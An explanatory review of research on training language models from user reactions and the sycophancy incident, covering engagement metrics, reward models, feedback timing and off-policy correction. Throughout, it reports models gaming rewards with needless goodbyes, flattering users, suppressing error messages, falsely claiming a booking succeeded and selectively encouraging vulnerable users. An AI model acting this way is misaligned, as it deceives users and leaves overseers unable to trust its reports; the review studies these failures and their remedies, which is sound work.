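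The model learned to produce closing phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" whether or not the conversation was over, because people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training set, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. When one user typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest hearts weight said goodbye each time. Another user greeted the model and got the reply "It was nice chatting with you." Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, since they can earn hearts without making the conversation better.

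The way Han and colleagues combined the rewards probably made this easier. The helpfulness model did not score answers to the prompts for hearts, so the general penalty was almost the only thing discouraging a useless goodbye. They suggest counting the hearts score only when an answer is also helpful.

### Making one reward depend on another

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, tested a similar idea on the AI search tool of RedNote, a Chinese social media app. They divided their rewards into essential requirements, such as factual grounding, and desirable qualities, such as a concise answer. The total reward is a product:

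reward = geometric mean of essential scores × weighted average of the other scores

Suppose answer A scores 0.3 for grounding and 1.0 for usefulness, while answer B scores 0.7 and 0.55. A simple average favours A, by 0.65 to 0.625. The product favours B, by 0.385 to 0.30, because usefulness can't make up for poor grounding. (The actual formula adds a small constant so that a single zero doesn't disrupt training.)

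The product did better than a weighted sum on six of seven groups of scores. Factual grounding was 0.984 with the product, compared with 0.971 with the weighted sum, and the quality of the evidence used was 0.71, compared with 0.59. The weighted sum had also improved factual grounding, which was 0.918 before reinforcement learning. All these scores came from the same judges that supplied the training reward.

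Wu and colleagues ran an A/B test of the new model against the one already in use, and users repeated their searches 2.81% less often with the new model. The test didn't include a model trained on the weighted sum, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the rewards. Those rewards came from fixed rules and language-model judges. Whether the same formula would prevent needless goodbyes in a model trained on heart reactions is untested.

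### CharacterFlywheel and version 12

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters are meant for company and entertainment, so Meta judged the model by the breadth and depth of users' engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged.

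The engineers built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and released the last eight to the public. In each cycle they sampled recent conversations, filtered out private or unsafe material, and paid annotators to compare possible answers. They trained a reward model on those comparisons, used it to select answers for supervised fine-tuning, and then used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each public version went through a seven-day A/B test.

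The table shows the changes in engagement. It also shows how often the reward model scored the new version's answer above the previous version's, with separate results for prompts from the public and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model wins, public prompts | Reward-model wins, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
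| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both measures of engagement. Nie and colleagues report that seven improved engagement, which is the count for each measure separately. On each measure, five of the gains were statistically significant.

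Some of the gains had little to do with learning from conversations. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and Nie and colleagues attribute a 1.7% gain in breadth, the version's entire gain, to that feature. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures unprompted, which they call the main cause of that version's improvement.

A more controlled test compared two models trained from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The first had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, which is good evidence that recent conversations are more useful for training than old ones.

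Version 12 shows how optimising too hard for a reward model's score can go wrong. Scored by the reward model, it was the best version yet on the public's prompts, with a win rate of 70.7%, but users engaged less deeply. Nie and colleagues think training had led the model to kinds of answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. This reward model had been trained on annotators' judgments, so paying for careful judgments doesn't remove the risk.

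The researchers concluded that the win rate should stay below 65%, and preferably around 60%. They also write that later versions kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The failed version's fall on internal prompts looks like a better warning sign, since no other version dropped below 49% on them. But both rules are little more than guesses, because there was only one clear failure to learn from.

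### Why Meta kept paid annotators

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do after an answer: continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart or a thumbs up or down, or write feedback. They decided that four biases made these models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the full answer that follows it, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to favour long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the good answer possible. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the reward favours flattery. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT, which the next section covers. Han and colleagues' chatbot had shown both patterns, as it asked fewer questions and said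 goodbye more often.

The other two biases come from the conversation around the answer. The ratio of positive to negative labels differs a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation. It can also predict them from whether the user already seemed happy before the latest answer. Neither shortcut makes a reward model prefer one answer to another for the same prompt, but both let it appear accurate while learning little about answers. Han and colleagues' predictor ranked a hearted answer above one without a heart 85% of the time on new conversations, and such shortcuts may explain some of that accuracy.

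Meta's engineers kept only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used them as extra scores when selecting answers for supervised fine-tuning. The main reward came from the annotators, who read a character's description and the conversation so far, then chose the more engaging of two answers. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor answers. The engineers had more control over these data than over users' reactions. For example, they filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji use so that the reward model would not learn to score answers by those features.

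Annotators also mildly challenged characters to test whether they stayed in role. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Most of that improvement came before the public launch.

Even annotators find it difficult to judge engagement consistently. In one experiment, three annotators compared the same pairs of answers. On new pairs where all three agreed, a reward model trained on their unanimous choices matched them 71% of the time, up from 67% before that training.

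Better reward data don't fix every unwanted behaviour. Nie and colleagues once removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not affect the score. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chat model copying the style of earlier messages in the prompts, and they now clean the prompts as well.

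### Why engagement is not the same as benefit

The character models did worse on most other tasks than the Llama model they were built from. The table compares the Llama model with version 7, the last before the public launch, and version 14.

| Test | Llama 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
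| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |

The losses in version 7 came from tuning the model for social chat. The product had not yet launched, so training on the public's conversations can't have caused them. During the later months of training on those conversations, most scores recovered at least partly, but MBPP fell another 11 points. Engagement rose in the same period, so it is a poor guide to whether a model is getting better at the tasks these scores measure.

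For a companion chatbot, programming scores may not matter much. A more basic problem is that the same behaviour can be a good or a bad sign. Meta's measure of continued conversation would have counted the shop owner's reply that COUNTIF gave the number of sales instead of the money as a success, whereas RedNote counts a repeated search as a failure, and Cursor does the same with a dissatisfied follow-up. Someone who sends a character twice as many messages may be having more fun or losing sleep because of it.

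Different signals can also have opposite effects. Rewarding heart reactions taught one chatbot to end conversations early, while rewarding replies seems to have taught another to provoke people into continuing. To find out whether users benefit, a developer could ask them some weeks later whether the time was well spent, or look at results outside the chat. Neither Meta project reports such a measure. The annotators' choices don't show whether users benefit either, because the annotators were also picking the more engaging answer.

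### A reward model from written follow-ups

WildReward, the reward model that Peng and colleagues built from WildChat, learns from what users write instead of from hearts or clicks. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b sort users' follow-up messages into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. They then reclassified as positive about 12,300 neutral messages that came close to a positive one and were about the same subject. After they dropped the remaining neutral cases, they had 186,000 answers labelled from 1 to 4.

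They trained Qwen3 models on these labels with ordinal regression, which replaces one four-way choice with three yes-or-no questions: whether the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Each question has its own binary cross-entropy loss, and the score is 1 plus the three "yes" probabilities. If the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.7. This method uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

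The researchers compared the result with eight reward models trained mostly on large sets of preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Test | WildReward-8B | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
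| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward came first on only two tests, the two that matter most for correcting errors. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model picks the right answer despite misleading cues such as length and style, and the PPE correctness test uses answers that are objectively right or wrong. Han and colleagues' heart predictor was weak at this kind of judgement. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about answers that are long but wrong, which would teach a reward model to give less weight to presentation.

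WildReward also worked as a training signal. Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts during training, WildReward scored them, and DPO trained the model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a reward model of similar size, scored the answers. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 55.7 to 63.5, and its GSM8K score from 83.6 to 87.9. When the model wrote all its answers before training began, the average reached only 58.6. Much of a reward model's value therefore comes from scoring new answers as the model being trained changes, which a fixed set of logged reactions can't do.

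Some of WildReward's skill at spotting correct answers may come from the judgement of gpt-oss-120b, a strong language model, rather than from users. When a user's follow-up was unclear, the labelling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to label the answer good or bad using its own judgement. Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels this affected. Comparing WildReward with a second reward model, trained on labels that gpt-oss-120b assigned without seeing any follow-ups, would show what the users added.

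With the amount of data held constant, reward models did better when trained on messages from ten times as many people, which suggests that users contributed something. But the messages may also have covered a wider range of requests, which could help regardless of who assigned the labels.

A small number of labels can also change such a reward model a great deal. Peng and colleagues corrected roughly 572 complaints about justified refusals, only 0.3% of the data. The 4-billion-parameter version trained without those corrections preferred the refusal of a harmful request 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with them. But the corrections also made the model worse at choosing the helpful answer to harmless requests, an effect Peng and colleagues don't discuss. The corrected model chose it 72% of the time, compared with 97% for the uncorrected one.

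## When users approve of wrong or harmful answers

The main objection to training on users' reactions is that a reaction can't reflect what the user didn't know. The shop owner sincerely thanked the assistant for a SUMIF formula that missed the rows marked "Mar", so training on that message, even if it were interpreted perfectly, would make the assistant more likely to repeat the mistake.

Approval can mislead for different reasons. The shop owner couldn't easily check the total. Another user may know that the assistant failed but still write "Thanks so much for trying!" before doing the job by hand. A third may like an answer that is bad for them. For example, someone who asks whether to mortgage their house to open a second shop may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that calls the plan brilliant. Reading messages more carefully helps only with the polite user, because the shop owner and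 the flattered user are sincere in their approval.

### How training can reward a hidden failure

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show why users who see only part of an assistant's work can teach it to hide mistakes. An assistant has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on the graphics card. The user sees only a log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, so that the log records any error, or add a command that suppresses error messages.

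When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the user thinks these are equally likely, they value such a log at −2, the average of the two outcomes' values, −5 and 1.

| What happens | True value to the user | What the log shows about CUDA | Value as the user judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 11 | Success | 11 |
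| Installation fails, error visible | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| Assistant doesn't try | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

If half of all installations succeed, normal logging is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average. Suppressing errors is actually worth 3.0, but the user judges it to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training on those judgments therefore teaches the assistant to suppress errors, even if nobody intends the deception. Collecting more judgments doesn't help, because the analysis already assumes an unlimited number.

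In general, let p be the user's suspicion that a silent log hides a failure, and r the extra harm of hiding it, which is 1 in the table. Hiding errors pays whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

When r is 1, honest logging earns more only if the user is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

An extremely suspicious user causes a different problem. Suppose only 10% of installations succeed and the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, because trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. But the user values a silent log at −4.4, so training teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning the assistant does worse work to avoid looking bad.

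One possible fix is to model what the user could see and believe, and to infer from their judgments what they value. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour. The method chose the right behaviour in three of them, though one of those was by luck. It failed in the case shown in the table because a success message looks the same whether or not the assistant would have suppressed an error, so a developer can't tell from the user's judgments that they dislike having errors suppressed. The method also requires precise knowledge of the user's beliefs, which a developer with millions of users doesn't have.

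There is some evidence that people can be misled in this way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports 150 hours of tests in which people judged models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparing their judgments with known correct answers showed that the training had made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

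### Small models that learned from reactions every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examines what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions for weeks. Kongsilp ran the experiment 127 times with simulated users, for up to a simulated year, using small Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day a model worked on 30 tasks, and a "judge" decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night a program trained an adapter on the accepted attempts, which Kongsilp calls lessons.

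The study is about a hypothetical model on a phone or laptop that learns from its own work, not from many users' pooled logs. But its main experiments compare ways of choosing which answers to learn from, and a company that pools logs also has to make that choice.

In most of them, the 0.6-billion-parameter model shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. Its score, which started at about 13 out of 100, measured how well its purchases on 50 unseen tasks matched the requests. The table gives average scores after 14 days, usually over five runs. The three readers are versions of a separate model that was given the request and the user's reaction but never the assistant's work.

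| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Users | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | Plain-spoken | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | Plain-spoken | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its review of its own attempt | Plain-spoken | 27.0 |
| The model, hearing the user | The same review plus the user's words | Plain-spoken | 23.1 |
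| None | No learning | Plain-spoken | 14.2 |
| First reader | The user's reaction | Plain-spoken | 39.7 |
| Second reader | The user's reaction | Sometimes polite or vague | 22.5 |
| Third reader | The user's reaction, if it was a clear verdict | Sometimes polite or vague | 45.1 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then got worse. They averaged 55 on day 7, or 45 if they also received user feedback, before falling to the scores in the table. Kongsilp repeated the version with user feedback in five new runs, each lasting a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, with three runs at zero. A single run judged by the true outcome still scored 61 after a year.

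#### Polite users and the second reader

The second reader failed because users were polite even when the model hadn't helped them. In one case the model bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this conversation its top score, so the failed attempt became a training example. Three of the five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after their first night of training and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

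Kongsilp then built a third reader that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but the fifth had learned from a single polite give-up on the first night and fell to zero.

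The four good runs then declined too, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. With the true outcome as judge, the average was still 61.8. The four runs may have declined because they took in only about two lessons a day, against about 20 with the true outcome. However, runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would test the explanation, but Kongsilp hasn't done this.

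#### How well bad lessons predicted the result

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. It was −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome, which had no failures among their lessons and all scored about 63.

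Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has stopped working produces only failed attempts, so the judge has nothing else to accept. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Among the 20 runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other thirteen ended at 28 or above, and the remaining run never learned from anything.

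#### Customers who couldn't see the result

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company by changing records in a database. The customer sees only the conversation. Models practised on the airline and shop tasks for 30 days, judged by either the true outcome or the third reader. Kongsilp tested them on all three kinds of task.

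| Model and judge | Test tasks completed, day 0 → day 30 | Lessons that had really succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 23% → 13% | 100% |
| 1.7B, third reader | 23% → 4% | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 21% → 13% | 100% |
| 0.6B, third reader | 21% → 15% | 20% |

The reader understood the customers correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights, the agent didn't do it, and the customer replied that this was all they needed. The reader's choices may have been no better than chance. In one of the larger model's runs, the agent completed only 17% of its practice tasks in the first five days, so a random choice of conversations would have contained about as many failures.

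The reactions were less useful for some tasks than for others. In conversations recorded before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of the completed shop tasks and 6% of the failed ones. For the airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of the completed ones and 30% of the failed ones, so approval was a sign of failure. This is likely because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the rules. People seldom thank an agent for refusing, and some praise it for complying.

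The larger model ended with a much lower score with the reader than with the true outcome. There were only three runs of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference is clearer on the airline tasks, where the true-outcome runs all ended at 35% and the reader's runs averaged 2%. The smaller model did slightly better with the reader. Even correct lessons lowered the overall scores, apparently because about three quarters of them came from airline tasks. With those lessons, the larger model fell from 32% to 10% on the phone tasks, which it never practised.

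#### What simulated users and small models leave open

All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop user, including how often it gave up politely. When the model bought nothing, the user gave up politely half the time, before the program adjusted for the user's personality. Real people may give up politely much less often. Kongsilp also built the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and its instructions included an example almost identical to the "thank you so much" message. The third reader succeeded on WebShop, but WebShop wasn't an independent test of it.

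Training mostly changed how often the WebShop models pressed "Buy Now". Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the tests. Training with the true outcome as judge raised this to 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. Larger models learning subtler skills than this simple skill might behave differently. The training method also differed between judges. With every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try at some failed tasks and was trained on the resulting preference pairs.

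A reader accepted at most six attempts on the first night, so a single attempt that politely gave up could make up most of that night's training. A company that trains on many users' logs wouldn't have this problem, but pooling wouldn't lower the share of failures among conversations where the user said thanks. The τ²-bench result is therefore more worrying for pooled data than the sudden WebShop failures.

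### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a real product is the update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

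OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards already used in reinforcement learning. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

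According to the second account, these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up has a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weight is 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the honest answer still does better on the main reward. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or scores.

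#### How much OpenAI blames the ratings

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

The accounts therefore support the claim that the ratings contributed, but don't show that the ratings were the main cause. To test that, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the new reward and compare the two models, and neither account reports doing so. The first account also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down as signals OpenAI uses to shape its models' behaviour, but doesn't present them as new, so the change may have been in how directly training rewarded them.

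#### What the tests missed and what changed

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

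The A/B test couldn't have been an independent check, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. If users' ratings favour flattery, a model trained on those ratings should also do well in a test that counts them.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, to consider an early trial with volunteers, and to announce even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI added that it was revising its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say in either account that it would stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

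### When people like answers that are bad for them

The GPT-4o ratings fit a wider finding that people often like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI system. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, although the conversations made them less inclined to be considerate.

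Similar evidence comes from a real product. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used automatic tools to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values, or lead the user to act against those values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In separate data from users who had rated answers, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got thumbs-up more often than average.

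Some of those users changed their minds. A few regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the researchers mostly measured the risk of harm rather than harm itself. Still, training a model to earn these ratings could lead to more such conversations.

#### Do preferences generally favour flattery?

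The effect is weaker and less uniform than these results may suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta had a language model grade answers in three collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers from competing models, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In most of the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable.

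But for invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points. An average over all conversations would hide this strong preference for agreement in cases where it can do harm. In Community Alignment, a collection with annotators from five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so those annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote in their own conversations, so they are probably a better guide to what a product's users would reward.

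Human preferences also aren't the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be after preference training. These models learned from published datasets, so the study doesn't show what a live product's thumbs-up ratings would do, but it suggests that removing those ratings wouldn't remove all sycophancy.

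#### A warning from simulations

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained small chat models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models learned to encourage users' harmful wishes. They also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed without the user seeing it.

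In another simulation, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves, and it behaved harmfully only with them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly didn't detect the change, because nothing in them triggered the harmful behaviour.

The researchers designed the simulated users so that bad answers could win their approval. The study therefore shows that such behaviour is possible but does not measure how common it would be. Later work makes parts of the result more plausible. In Kongsilp's study, simulated airline customers thanked the agent for failed tasks, although nobody had designed them to reward deception. Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave risky conversations high ratings. None of this later work tests whether a model in public use learns to single out vulnerable people.

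### Possible remedies

#### Waiting for the outcome

A user who couldn't judge an answer at first may be able to judge it later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A purchase that failed to meet the user's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. Suppose the user wants an 8K television and none is available. If the assistant falsely says that one model is 8K, the user is pleased and buys it, which scores −1. If the assistant is honest, the user is disappointed but buys nothing, which scores 0.

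When simulated users rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training on those ratings raised their satisfaction, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. Both measures rose when the users saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their rating. In a study with real participants, showing simulated outcomes before asking for ratings also led to better decisions and higher satisfaction.

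This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, though the models were small and the researchers could easily reveal the outcome because every product's true features were on record. For real logs, Kongsilp suggests using later actions such as returned goods and cancelled bookings, which politeness is unlikely to influence. But the company never learns about many outcomes. The shop owner may copy the wrong total into a tax return and not mention it again, or never find the mistake. Delayed ratings would catch people who regret sending a message, but not people who still hold a false belief that the assistant encouraged.

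#### Checking with tools or experts

A company can also check the result directly. In Kongsilp's experiments, WebShop runs kept their gains over 60 days or a year only when they were judged by the true outcome. For the spreadsheet, a program could run the formula on a small table that has a known total and includes a row marked "Mar". Many requests, such as those for relationship advice, can't be tested this way.

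Experts can judge some of the answers that users misjudge, but they are expensive and can be wrong. In the 2024 tests, models learned to mislead people who were judging answers for researchers, and OpenAI overruled its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Experts may be most useful for finding out where users' reactions can be trusted. By checking 400 randomly chosen conversations in which customers had thanked the agent, reviewers could estimate a failure rate of about 80% to within 4 percentage points. The company could then stop using thanks as a reward for that kind of task.

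#### Ignoring unclear reactions

By ignoring unclear reactions, Kongsilp's third reader let through far fewer cases where the user politely gave up than the second reader did, but it learned from only 10% to 13% of the model's successful WebShop attempts. That low share would matter less with a very large log.

The method does not address users' sincere mistakes. The reader was 99% confident that the customer whose flights had not been cancelled was satisfied, and the customer was. Kongsilp therefore recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. That rule would keep a complaint that a program crashes and discard a customer's thanks for a database change they never saw. It wouldn't stop users from rewarding flattery, since there is often nothing for them to check.

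#### Adding a separate safety reward

A developer can add a reward for safety or honesty that doesn't depend on users. GPT-4o had a main reward that discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI thinks the other changes weakened its influence. Multiplying the rewards, as RedNote did for its search tool, would make it harder for approval to outweigh honesty, but only if the honesty score is accurate.

Harmful answers that users approve of are difficult to prevent. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the answer that posed the greater risk to the user's beliefs or values. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, adding safety examples improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second model to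 remove harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking simulation the assistant stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one instead.

Automatic judges can also make a model sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that sound good but were likely to make a judge favour agreement. A small model trained with judges that emphasised those values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with judges that played them down.

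A safety reward therefore has to check whether the user is right, so that it can distinguish warranted agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that first labels each claim as, for example, valid, invalid or contested, and then judges the answer. It matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers used it to measure sycophancy, and it might do worse as a training reward, because a model trained on it would learn to exploit its mistakes.

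## Repeated updates and changing data

Training a model on users' reactions changes the answers it gives to later users. The reactions already in the log were to the previous model's answers. Developers can mostly ignore this if they train once, but not if they update a product every month or every few hours.

### Why logs go stale

The model's answers change fastest because training is meant to change them. Once the assistant answers the shop owner's question with SUMIF, further training on old complaints about COUNTIF does little to improve it.

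Requests change too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, a private test that the company builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. Tasks in the third edition require changes to more than twice as many files and lines of code as tasks in the first. Developers have also begun to use AI for other work, such as monitoring experiments and analysing data. Ordinary requests may be changing more slowly than the test, because Cursor makes each edition harder partly to keep it useful.

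Users also adapt to the model. Someone who has learned that an assistant gets formulas wrong may stop asking for them. Complaints about formulas then become rarer even though the formulas are no better.

### Correcting for the old model

Statisticians have a standard way to reuse data from an old policy. They multiply each logged answer by an importance weight:

weight = probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the old model

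Suppose the old assistant answered the March question with COUNTIF 60% of the time and SUMIF 40%, and users accepted only SUMIF. The new version gives SUMIF 80% of the time, so each logged SUMIF answer gets a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2. In a log of 100 answers, the 40 acceptances count as 80, so the developer can estimate an 80% acceptance rate without releasing the new version. In training, an answer's weight also sets how much it contributes to the update.

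*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) applies this method to logs from search engines and advertising systems. The method requires the probability the old model gave each answer, which the system should record when it gives the answer. WildChat doesn't include these probabilities.

#### Why the weights fail for long answers

An answer's weight, like its probability, is a product over all its tokens. If the new model makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more probable, the answer's weight is 1.05^100, or about 131. If it makes each token of another 100-token answer 5% less probable, that answer's weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The first answer then counts over 20,000 times as much as the second.

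Those are extreme cases, because real changes go in both directions and partly cancel. If each token's ratio is instead equally likely to be 1.05 or 0.95, the average squared weight is 1.0025 raised to the number of tokens. Dividing the number of logged answers by this average gives a common measure of how much information is left.

| Length of answer | Average squared weight | What 10,000 logged answers are worth |
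|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.28 | about 7,800 answers |
| 1,000 tokens | 12.1 | about 820 answers |
| 5,000 tokens | 264,000 | less than one answer |

This correction works for a short chat reply, but a coding session is too long for it. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a single training attempt at a coding task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

#### Ways to tame the weights

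The simplest remedy is to cap the weights, so that no answer counts more than, say, 10 times. This reduces the noise but introduces a bias, because the cap undercounts the answers that the new model is much more likely to give than the old one.

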